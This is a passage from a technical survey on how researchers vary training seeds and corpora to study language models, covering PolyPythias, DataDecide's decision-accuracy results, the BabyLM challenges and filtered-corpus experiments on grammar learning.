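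Van der Wal and colleagues then looked for warning signs in the weights. They summarized each checkpoint with statistics such as the average size and spread of the weights, and fitted a model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the two failed runs skipped one and later returned to an earlier state. The failed runs departed from the usual order long before their test scores fell. But final performance could be predicted reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much computation by stopping a bad run.

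Two failures in ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, since the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%. They also don't establish that larger models fail more often. If all 50 runs were equally likely to fail, two failures would occur at the same model size about 18% of the time.

### What this means for a comparison between Pythia models

The original 410M run was not one of the outliers, so there is no sign that earlier work on that model described an unusual run. Differences between widely separated model sizes are also reliable on tasks the models can do, because larger models consistently beat smaller ones there. Small differences between two runs trained from scratch are less reliable, such as those between models trained on the standard and deduplicated Piles.

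PolyPythias helps with that comparison at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, where a researcher can now compare the one deduplicated model with ten standard ones. This reduces the standard deviation of the difference due to seeds from $1.41\sigma$ to about $1.05\sigma$, and the researcher can estimate $\sigma$ from the ten standard models. At 410 million parameters, the researcher must also decide whether to exclude the two failed runs. Excluding them makes the test more sensitive, but it assumes that the deduplicated run is not a milder failure of the same kind.

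The pronoun experiment is better protected because each treated run shares its starting checkpoint and data order with its control. Biderman and colleagues insisted on this because earlier work had suggested that data order alone could change a model's bias. But a single pair shows the effect for only one seed. Among the MultiBERTs, pronoun swapping reduced bias for most seeds but not all. CrowS-Pairs, one of the two tests in the Pythia experiment, compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped versions. Its scores also varied widely across the PolyPythias seeds, which Van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to the test's poor reliability than to real differences in bias. Either way, a small change in the CrowS-Pairs score between one pair of runs is weak evidence of an effect.

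### Above 410 million parameters

Biderman and colleagues considered repeating Pythia's training runs with different seeds but decided against it, because they thought that doing so rigorously at every size would be "ruinously expensive" and that one copy of each model was the best use of their resources. Van der Wal and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Pythia, repeated only the small sizes, so all 45 new runs together took roughly half the computation of one 12B run.

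This solution leaves the five sizes from 1 to 12 billion parameters with one run for each version of the Pile. Some of Pythia's findings appear only at these sizes. Biderman and colleagues reported that, after step 65,000, accuracy on a task began to depend on how often the relevant terms had appeared in training, but only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Training the small models again with other seeds cannot show whether that threshold would move, because the small models largely lack the effect.

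The evidence on how seeds affect larger models is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues found that runs with different seeds agree more as models grow, and the ten 7-billion-parameter runs had similar scores on large tests. But the only runs that failed in PolyPythias were at its largest size, and EleutherAI had to replace its first 1B run after a loss spike. Larger models may give more similar results when training goes normally but run into training problems more often.

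For models that take too much compute to retrain, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a score varies between the last few checkpoints of one run. This can show that a difference is too small to trust, but not that a whole run went wrong, because a failed run may have a low score that barely changes between checkpoints.

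## Many training corpora at small scale

A developer choosing a training corpus usually trains a small model on each candidate, then trains the large model on the corpus that gave the best results. One such method, RegMix, assumes that mixtures of text rank in roughly the same order at larger model sizes. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, calls this rank invariance. Developers rarely find out whether the assumption held, because they train the large model only on the chosen corpus. Even if that model does well, a rejected corpus might have produced a better one.

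Checking a choice of corpus requires training large models on the rejected corpora too. Pythia is of limited use for this because it has only two versions of one corpus, and PolyPythias uses a single corpus. The alternative is to train small models on many varied corpora, then train on every corpus at the largest model size the budget allows.

### DataDecide's 1,050 models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora with three seeds each. Every model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 100 billion tokens. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that a fifth of that ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, but developers often train small models past this optimum because small models are cheaper to run.

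The corpora include popular web collections such as C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. They also include Dolma 1.7, which mixes web text with other sources such as code and Reddit posts. Many of the rest are variations on these. Some are the same web text filtered for quality in different ways, three mix Dolma with DCLM in different proportions, and four leave out part of Dolma. For models of the same size, the learning rate, batch size and number of training tokens are the same for every corpus. But larger models train on more text, so models of different sizes differ in the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters.

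Magnusson and colleagues trained all three seeds to completion at the target size of 1 billion parameters. At smaller sizes, they stopped the second and third seeds once a run had used 25% of a 1B run's compute. By their published settings, this limit cuts short only the 750M runs, since a complete 530M run uses 24%.

Training the whole suite took an estimated $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token. This is about four times the compute needed to train Pythia-12B once. The 75 runs at the target size used about 60% of the suite's compute. Magnusson and colleagues report that the project took about 820,000 H100 GPU hours.

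### Decision accuracy

Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of corpora for which a small experiment picks the one that wins at the larger scale. Let $y_i$ be the score of the 1B models trained on corpus $i$, averaged over three seeds, and $\hat{y}_i$ the score that the small experiment gives or predicts for that corpus. With $n$ corpora there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and

$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\left[(\hat{y}_i - \hat{y}_j)(y_i - y_j) > 0\right].$$

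The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 when the same corpus ranks higher in both the small experiment and the 1B models, and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 50% on average.

Suppose three corpora produce these scores:

| Corpus | Score at 150M | Score at 1B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 |
| B | 41 | 50 |
| C | 37 | 45 |

The small models correctly rank A and B above C but wrongly rank B above A, so decision accuracy is two thirds. A developer who relied on this ranking would choose B and lose two points. If the small models had instead ranked A first and reversed B and C, decision accuracy would still be two thirds, but the developer would have chosen the best corpus. Decision accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, regardless of how many points the developer would lose because of it.

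The accuracy of these predictions also depends on which corpora are compared. Any experiment will identify the better corpus more reliably when the corpora are very different than when they are nearly identical. DataDecide contains both easy and hard pairs, so its averages are a poor guide to how often small models can be used to identify the better of, say, two slightly different filters.

### How often small models pick the winner

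Magnusson and colleagues scored each model by its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and the ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at 1 billion for about 80% of them. A 150M run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1B run, so trying all 25 corpora at this size takes about half the compute of training one 1B model. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. An unfinished run of a larger model predicted the better corpus about as well as a finished run of a smaller model that used the same compute.

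Some of the errors come from noise in the 1B results, not from the small models. The standard deviation between seeds at 1B reached 2 percentage points for some corpora on most tests. With that much variation, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so chance can decide the "true" winner on a single test when two corpora are close. Averaging ten tests reduces this problem but does not remove it.

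Ranking models at one size cannot anticipate a crossover, where one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. Scaling laws can in principle, because they extrapolate the trend for each corpus separately. Magnusson and colleagues' basic version first predicts the loss on a test from the training compute $C$, and then the accuracy from the loss:

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b.$$

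For each corpus, they fitted the constants to models of at least three sizes and extrapolated the curves to 1B. They tried eight variants, and none led to better decisions than ranking models at a single size with the same compute. The accuracy predictions of the five best variants were off by about 3 points on average at 1B. Errors that shift every corpus's prediction equally don't change the ranking, but errors that differ between corpora can, because they can easily be larger than the gap between two corpora.

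The result suggests that true crossovers were fairly rare among these corpora. Magnusson and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but they also saw the trends cross frequently and could not easily tell real crossovers from noise. All eight methods were simple baselines, so a better one may still beat direct ranking. Some developers already prefer to extrapolate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports training 33 small models, from 36 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on each candidate mixture and choosing the mixture by its predicted scores at the target scale. The developers did this because the best mixture in a small experiment may not be the best one for the full run.

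### Some tests separate corpora better than others

The 80% figure hides large differences between tests. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, small models predicted the winner with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. HellaSwag needed far more compute. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, only unfinished runs of the 1B models did much better than guessing.

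Part of the difficulty is that accuracy discards information. A model that raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20% has improved, but its accuracy stays the same if a wrong answer still has a higher probability. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also ranked the small models by the average probability they gave to the right answer, while still judging the 1B models by accuracy. This worked at least as well as ranking by accuracy at most small sizes. With 0.01% of the target compute, roughly enough to train a 10M model, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on tests including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. On two programming tests, switching to probabilities raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80%. The switch did not help on two mathematics tests, and accuracy was the better predictor close to the target size.

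Surprisingly, the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, often worked just as well. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect whether the model's training text covered the subject of the test. If so, researchers can use a small model to identify the better corpus even when it can't answer any of the questions correctly.

*Signal and Noise* examines why some tests are more predictable than others. It defines a test's signal as the gap between the best and worst models trained on the different corpora, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of a model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. If 25 models score between 45 and 55, with an average of 50, and a typical model's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 over those checkpoints, the signal is 0.2, the noise is 0.01 and their ratio is 20. This ratio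 predicted decision accuracy with a correlation of 0.79 across tests, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone.

To justify using checkpoints in place of extra seeds, the team trained 20 more models at 1B, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores varied more between seeds also tended to vary more between checkpoints ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). The signal is less stable because it is calculated from only the two most extreme models and changes with the set of corpora. For example, a test that easily separates C4 from DCLM may be useless for detecting the effect of removing Reddit from Dolma.

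The same work compares ordinary test scores with bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which 150M models agreed with 1B models.

| Test | Ordinary score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (simple science) | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 89.0 | 92.0 |
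| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| Average score on 30 tests | 77.0 | 83.7 |

The large gains in mathematics come partly from predicting an easier target. *Signal and Noise* defines decision accuracy with the same score at both sizes, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that the small models predicted which 1B models would assign a higher probability to correct solutions, not which would solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues found the same pattern on their two mathematics tests, where decision accuracy passed 80% only when they ranked the 1B models, as well as the small ones, by probability. They left open whether this change of target is legitimate.

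Using only part of a test can improve decision accuracy. The 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test did. The team suspected that mislabelled questions cause some of the noise, and found that 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. About seven would be there by chance, so the evidence for that explanation is weak. Averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints is a simpler remedy, and raised decision accuracy for the 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3% when 60M models predicted the 1B ranking.

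### Taking code or Reddit out of the corpus

Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to study how to choose training data, but five of its corpora also form a counterfactual training experiment. The control is the full Dolma 1.7. The other four are Dolma 1.7 without code, without code or mathematics, without Reddit, and without Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. DataDecide includes models of all 14 sizes trained from scratch on each corpus. Researchers can therefore test whether training on code improves a model's answers to questions unrelated to programming, and whether the effect grows with model size. Comparing models trained without code to models trained without code or mathematics shows the effect of also removing mathematics.

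In these experiments, all arms at a given size train on the same number of tokens, so a model without code trains on more of everything else. The comparison therefore measures the effect of replacing code with more of the rest of Dolma, and any improvement could come from the extra web text. Removing a source also doesn't remove all text of that kind. The remaining web pages probably still contain some code and may quote Reddit posts. Testing a claim about models trained on no code would require filtering code out of the whole corpus.

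The three seeds at 1B give some protection against chance, but if a test's scores vary by 2 points between seeds, an effect smaller than about 3 points would be hard to distinguish from that variation. For small effects, a researcher would do better to use a less noisy test or check whether the effect appears consistently at several model sizes.

Magnusson and colleagues rank these arms and focus on how well small models predict the ranking. *Rewriting History* (2025) notes that research that retrains models on whole altered corpora has generally aimed to improve performance more than to explain behavior. It proposes starting with a hypothesis about specific documents, for example that a model learns a fact because the fact's subject and object appear together in the text, then changing those documents and retraining. DataDecide's ablations are too coarse to test such a hypothesis, but they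 can show which source to examine more closely.

### Larger models and longer runs

The open-sci-ref project tested corpus rankings with more compute and fewer corpora. *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025), the version before Nezhurina and colleagues' nine-corpus comparison, trained models of 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on eight corpora. It used 300 billion tokens for the main comparison and trained a 1.7B model on a trillion tokens from each of the three best corpora. Each trillion-token run took about $10^{22}$ operations, 14 times as many as DataDecide's largest runs.

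Nemotron-CC-HQ ranked first at every model size, followed by DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, and the gaps between corpora widened as the models grew. This stable order supports the use of small experiments, but the eight corpora differ a great deal, so most of these comparisons are easier than choosing between two filters for the same web pages. In the project's next version, however, MixtureVitae rose in the ranking as models grew.

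*FLUX* (2026), which introduces a corpus of that name, reports that FLUX had the highest average score at 530 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, followed by DCLM and then FineWeb. But the order of FLUX and DCLM reversed on three of the nine tests between 530M and 1B, including ARC Easy, the test that small models predicted with the least compute in DataDecide. Seed variation could explain some of the reversals, particularly on ARC Challenge, where the two corpora were only 0.1 points apart at 1B.

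Mixtures of the same sources in different proportions also tend to rank similarly at small and large model sizes. *Olmix* (2026) compared small models with 1B models trained on the same mixtures and found a rank correlation of about 0.89 or more once the small models had at least 15 million parameters. It scored the models by bits per byte, a metric that favors stable rankings.

Repeated text can produce real crossovers. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) trained models on repeated passes through a small set of Wikipedia-derived text. At 35 million parameters, 36 passes gave a lower loss than 24, but at 80 million, 24 passes gave the lower loss by 0.139, a large difference. The amount of training can matter as much as model size. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), text from the 95th to 99th percentile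 of quality was best at first, but a broader selection from the 90th to 99th overtook it after about 14 billion tokens. With ten times as much text available, the narrower selection stayed ahead throughout. So a short experiment may favor a small, carefully filtered corpus that the full run would have to repeat too often. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight change in learning rate can reverse a ranking even at a single model size, so some failed predictions may reflect poor tuning.

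### New prediction methods tested on DataDecide

Because all of DataDecide's models are public, other researchers can test new ways of predicting which corpus will do better without training any models. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) had a much more capable model write solutions to test questions. They then measured how well DataDecide's small models predicted those solutions, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was more confident about. With models of under 100 million parameters, they reached a decision accuracy of 80.8% on two tests. The older measures needed at least 100 times as much compute to match this.

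Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, reported a decision accuracy above 85% using a 4M model, which takes about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Their best measure is how often the small model's five most likely predictions include the next token of a written solution, with more weight given to common tokens. A model can predict the tokens of a solution in this way long before it can produce one. However, they chose this measure from 80 after seeing the results for the same 25 corpora, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

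Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, reduced the cost of testing the models. They borrowed a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $z$ and a sharpness $d$. The predicted probability of a right answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(\theta - z)}},$$

and $\theta$ grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. They estimated the properties of the questions from models trained on five of the corpora. For the other 20 corpora, 50 questions per test were then enough to match or beat the usual scaling laws on seven of the ten tests. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande the method found no useful trend, which they attribute to questions that are too much alike. HellaSwag is not hopeless, however, since simply ranking the 150M models by their accuracy on it gives the right answer for 74%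 of pairs.

Other papers use DataDecide for different purposes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses its repeated seeds to study groups of models that differ only by chance. *Meta Models* (2026) tries to predict a model's final scores from its training history. It points out that DataDecide's published test results stop at 89% of planned training for the 530M models and at 41% for the 750M models, so treating the last published score as final will underestimate the 750M models in particular.

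### What a ranking leaves unexplained

DataDecide can show that one corpus produces a higher average score than another, but not how. For example, after a trillion tokens in the long open-sci-ref runs, the model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ averaged 0.66 on eleven tests, against 0.57 for the model trained on DCLM. Most of that lead came from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, on which the DCLM model scored close to chance. On the other nine tests, the averages were 0.68 and 0.65. The team suggests that Nemotron-CC-HQ did well on MMLU because it contains machine-written text resembling instructions, which may have taught the model to handle multiple-choice questions. To test that explanation, they would need to remove this text and train again.

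An average can also combine opposite effects. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) trained pairs of small models and found that the corpus that gave better results on judging whether sentences are acceptable gave worse results on tracking a changing situation. Which corpus has the higher average then depends on how many tests of each type the average includes.

The other main limit is that a decision accuracy of 80% describes agreement with models of about 1 billion parameters, all trained at one ratio of tokens to parameters and tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. Patel and colleagues know of no comparable suite for difficult reasoning tasks, which models of this size mostly fail. The compute needed to extend the check to larger models grows quickly. Koh and colleagues fitted a relationship between 1B and 7B models on one corpus, then tested whether it held for another.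 They could test only one additional corpus because training a single pair of models on a trillion tokens took thousands of H100 hours.

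## Training on a child's amount of language: BabyLM and filtered corpora

Developers who compare corpora using 150-million-parameter models want to predict what a larger model will do. But some questions are about learning from small amounts of text, and a large model would be the wrong way to study them. For example, linguists have long disagreed about whether children hear enough language to work out its grammar from examples alone. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that they do not. What children hear is compatible with many grammars, yet they reliably learn the right one, so he concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language. This is called the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Researchers can test it with a neural network that lacks such constraints, but only if the network's training text is about as limited as a child's. A model trained on trillions of words may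 succeed because its training text contained thousands of examples of a construction that children almost never hear.

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. That is 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which they round up to 100 million. Language models typically train on a thousand to ten thousand times as much.

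Models also allow experiments that researchers cannot do on children, such as randomly assigning some to grow up with two languages. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* trained GPT-2 models on matched datasets of 100 million words, some in one language and some in two. The bilingual models did about as well in the first language as the monolingual ones and also did well in the second.

Training on so little text also takes little compute. The BabyLM organizers trained one 120-million-parameter baseline for ten passes over its corpus using only about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, so a university group can train several seeds for each arm.

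### The first two BabyLM challenges

BabyLM is an annual competition, first held in 2023, in which teams try to train the best model on a fixed number of words. The Strict track allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. In 2023, teams in these tracks had to use the organizers' corpus, but they can now choose their own text within the limit. Transcribed or scripted speech, mainly subtitles, made up 56% of the first corpus. Only 5% of that corpus was speech addressed to children, because fewer than 10 million words of such transcripts were available.

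Thirty-one teams submitted 162 models in 2023. The organizers tested grammar with BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical English sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. ELC-BERT, a variant of BERT that won both Strict tracks, scored 85% after training on 100 million words. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, scored 84%.

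ELC-BERT also beat Llama 2 overall, by 0.74 to 0.71, but only because of a test called MSGS, which counted for 20% of the total. For MSGS, researchers fine-tune a model on examples that fit both a grammatical rule, such as "the sentence contains an adjective", and a superficial one, such as "the sentence contains the word *the*". They then test it on sentences that fit only one of the rules. Scores run from −1, for always following the superficial rule, to 1, for always following the grammatical one. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. Llama 2 did slightly better on the other tests combined.

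The MSGS score still matters for arguments about learnability. Earlier work found that models like RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, needed more than a billion words of training text before they favored grammatical rules on average. ELC-BERT favored them after training on a tenth of that. So when one kind of network fails to learn something from a child's amount of text, another kind may succeed.

Only two Strict models beat the best Strict-Small model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, even though the Strict models trained on ten times as much text. Many teams tried curriculum learning, which usually means ordering the training text from simple to complex, but it rarely helped much.

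*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that GPT-BERT won the next edition. The model's developers trained it both to predict the next token, as GPT models do, and to fill in hidden tokens, as BERT does. Entries that used more compute tended to score higher, partly because extra passes over the same text helped. No entry in a separate track for images and text beat the organizers' own models.

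GPT-BERT was trained on about as much language as a child hears, but the text was not much like what children hear. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) estimates that only 19% of it was transcribed speech. Two thirds came from FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational text.

### A limit on exposure but not on compute

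In 2025 the organizers limited the total amount of text a model could process, counting repetitions. The limit is 100 million words for Strict-Small and a billion for Strict, which allows ten passes over a corpus of the maximum size. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that children do not hear the same input hundreds of times, and that long training runs favor well-funded groups.

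They decided against limiting compute, even though a limit might make the competition fairer. It is unclear how much computation a child's brain performs, and by some estimates it exceeds what BabyLM entries use. Counting operations is also harder than counting words and might discourage teams from entering. A well-funded team can still try many more hyperparameter settings than its rivals, but other groups should be able to afford to reproduce the recipe it finds.

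Teams must also submit checkpoints every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion, so a full Strict run has 28. Researchers can use them to compare how models and children progress.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute was no longer strongly related to scores in either Strict track. One would expect this if extra passes over the training data had been the main way compute raised scores. However, the Strict track had only seven models, too few to reveal a moderate relationship.

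New methods beat the previous winner, GPT-BERT, only at the smaller budget. The organizers retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline. In the Strict track, its best version averaged 43.5 over tests of language ability and similarity to humans, while the best new model averaged 39.0. In Strict-Small, two new models reached 42.3, compared with 37.4 for GPT-BERT. As in earlier years, the most successful teams changed the architecture or the training objective, and curriculum learning was popular but less effective.

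The checkpoints showed that abilities develop at different times. BLiMP scores rose throughout training, but scores on a test of choosing past tenses for invented verbs such as "veed" did not change for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise. An experiment that stopped at 10 million words could have missed this learning.

BabyLM allows too little training text for studying how models learn a task from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace fine-tuning with prompting in their evaluation, but the models could not reliably learn tasks this way. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism this requires develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

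All BabyLM entries through 2025 were in English. The 2026 edition added a track in which teams train one model on English, Dutch and Chinese, with 100 million words in total. The data come from the 45-language collection assembled in *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2026). Because the same content takes a different number of bytes in each language, the organizers count 105 megabytes of Dutch or 98.9 megabytes of Chinese as equal to 100 megabytes of English.

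*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the best grammar scores on the leaderboard as of May 6, 2026, while the competition was still open: 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. Each language has its own test, so the scores are not directly comparable across languages. The English score is also not directly comparable with ELC-BERT's 85% in 2023, when there was no exposure limit and the organizers had removed test sentences containing rare words. To discourage teams from tailoring models to the known tests, the organizers announce some tests only shortly before the deadline. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports that one of that year's late tests was the English part of Global PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge.

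### How to remove a construction from a corpus

A BabyLM score shows how much a model learned from its text, but not which sentences it learned from. Filtered-corpus experiments investigate this by removing every detectable instance of a construction, training a new model from scratch, and testing whether it still accepts the construction. If it does, either the model generalized from other sentences or the filter missed some instances.

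Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, applied this method to phrases such as "a beautiful five days". The construction is unusual because it uses "a" with a plural noun and puts the adjective before the number. English speakers accept it even though they rarely hear it.

To find these phrases in the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus, Misra and Mahowald labelled each word's part of speech and wrote a search pattern. They estimated how many instances it missed by running a much looser search and checking the results by hand. After several revisions, the pattern found 17 of the 18 instances in the final hand-checked set, and the one it missed appeared to contain a typo. The pattern found 2,448 instances in the corpus's 11.5 million utterances, or about 0.02%.

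They then trained 12-layer transformers on the corpus with and without these utterances, making up to 20 passes and averaging over three seeds. Their 2,027 test sentences contained phrases that people had rated above 7 out of 10 for acceptability and that did not appear in the corpus. Each phrase had four faulty versions. One swapped the adjective and number, and the other three omitted the article, the adjective and the number respectively.

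Comparing raw probabilities would be misleading, because a phrase made of common words is likely to have a higher probability whether or not it is grammatical. Misra and Mahowald therefore scored a construction $\mathcal{C}$ by

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \ln \frac{p_m(\mathcal{C} \mid \text{the words before it})}{p_u(\mathcal{C})},$$

where $p_m$ is the model's probability, $p_u$ is the probability based only on how common each token is in that training corpus, and $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the length of the construction. Recalculating $p_u$ for each corpus also corrects for changes that the filter makes to word frequencies. The model got an item right only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty ones.

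Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% of the items right, and models trained without the construction got 47%. Both did much better than chance. If all five phrases were scored at random, the correct one would come first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, or one half to the fourth power, but that treats the four comparisons as independent when they all involve the same correct phrase. Simple models that predict each word from only the one or three words before it got every item wrong, so short word sequences cannot explain the result.

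To check that the models had not just learned to accept odd word orders, Misra and Mahowald also replaced the original phrases, such as "a beautiful five days", with versions such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this invented order got only 37% right when tested on it, but about 43% right on the normal construction, which was absent from their training data. The models evidently learned the normal construction better from other English text than they learned the invented order from 2,448 examples.

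Further filtering suggested that this support comes from related patterns in which English treats a plural amount as singular. "A few days is all we need" does this, much as "a beautiful five days" does. When Misra and Mahowald removed such patterns along with the construction itself, the construction's average probability fell by 36.5%, even though they repeated other utterances to keep the amount of training constant. Removing the same amount of other text had little effect, so losing those patterns mattered more than losing data.

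### Wider and narrower uses of the method

A result for one construction could be an exception. Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows That Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, filtered examples of a wide range of grammatical phenomena out of adult text. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The transformers predicted text better, but both types generalized about equally well, and surprisingly well, to the constructions that had been removed.

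Researchers can also alter a corpus to decide between two explanations of how a model learns something. In *Testing Learning Hypotheses Using Neural Networks by Manipulating Learning Data* (2024), Leong and Linzen asked how English speakers learn which verbs sound wrong in the passive. For example, we can say "the meeting lasted an hour" but not "an hour was lasted by the meeting". A learner might notice that a verb seldom appears in the passive or infer the restriction from the verb's meaning. Leong and Linzen first showed that a model's judgments resembled people's, then changed the training text to remove the evidence for each explanation. How often a verb appeared in the passive significantly affected the model's judgments, but the evidence about its meaning did not.

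This design is more informative than testing only whether a model still accepts a construction after filtering. Under both explanations, an ordinary model would learn the exceptions, so results from an ordinary model cannot distinguish between them. But the result applies to the model, and children may have better evidence about meaning because they also observe what people are talking about.

### PoSH-Bench

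Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, applied filtering to the constructions at the center of the debate about children. Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, covers four:

- Yes/no questions. The correct form is "Will the man who did read the book leave?", with "will" moved to the front from the main clause. A learner who moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence would produce "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
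- Binding, which determines what words like "herself" can refer to. "The boy said the girl likes herself" is acceptable, but with "himself" it is not.
- Islands, which are phrases that a question word cannot move out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is acceptable, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- The contraction "wanna". "When do you wanna laugh?" is acceptable, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not, even though "Who do you want to laugh?" is.

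Yang and colleagues built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, which covers most estimates of what children hear by the age of five. About three quarters of each corpus is transcribed speech. They defined direct evidence as sentences that support the correct rule and contradict a plausible wrong one. For yes/no questions, they removed any question with a relative clause attached to its subject, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" For binding, they removed any sentence in which two or more nouns or pronouns came before a word like "herself". The first filter removed about 0.22% of sentences and the second about 0.067%.

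They found no comparable direct evidence to filter out for islands or "wanna". The control corpora have the same number of sentences as the filtered ones but include direct evidence at its natural rate. Another corpus of 100 million words is unfiltered.

The test contains 4,500 sentence pairs, 500 for each of nine types. The model should assign the acceptable sentence $s$ of $T$ tokens the lower perplexity,

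$$\mathrm{PPL}(s) = p(s)^{-1/T},$$

which measures how badly the model predicts the sentence per token. The table gives the percentage of pairs that transformers got right, averaged over three seeds.

| Phenomenon | 10M words, evidence removed | 10M, evidence kept | 50M, evidence removed | 50M, evidence kept | 100M, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
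| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can generalize in all four categories from 10 million words without direct evidence, because every score in the first column is significantly above 50%. For yes/no questions and binding, the only two categories they filtered, the margins are just 5.7 and 2.8 points. The significance tests also treat the sentence pairs as independent, although the team generated them from a small number of templates. Scores on yes/no questions fell as the corpus grew and were no longer significantly above chance at 100 million words, so it is hard to claim that these models learned the rule.

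The binding average combines very different scores. After training on 50 million words without direct evidence, the models got 79.9% right on sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself". But a model could pass this test by matching "herself" to the nearest noun, without knowledge of sentence structure. On sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where a misleading noun is part of the subject, the models got 50.3% right.

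The "wanna" scores have a similar weakness. A model could score "When do you wanna laugh?" higher than "Who do you wanna laugh?" because "who" rarely goes with "laugh". Yang and colleagues did not compare "wanna" directly with "want to" because "want to" is much more common in the training text. This keeps that difference in frequency from affecting the scores, but the test still does not isolate the rule about contraction.

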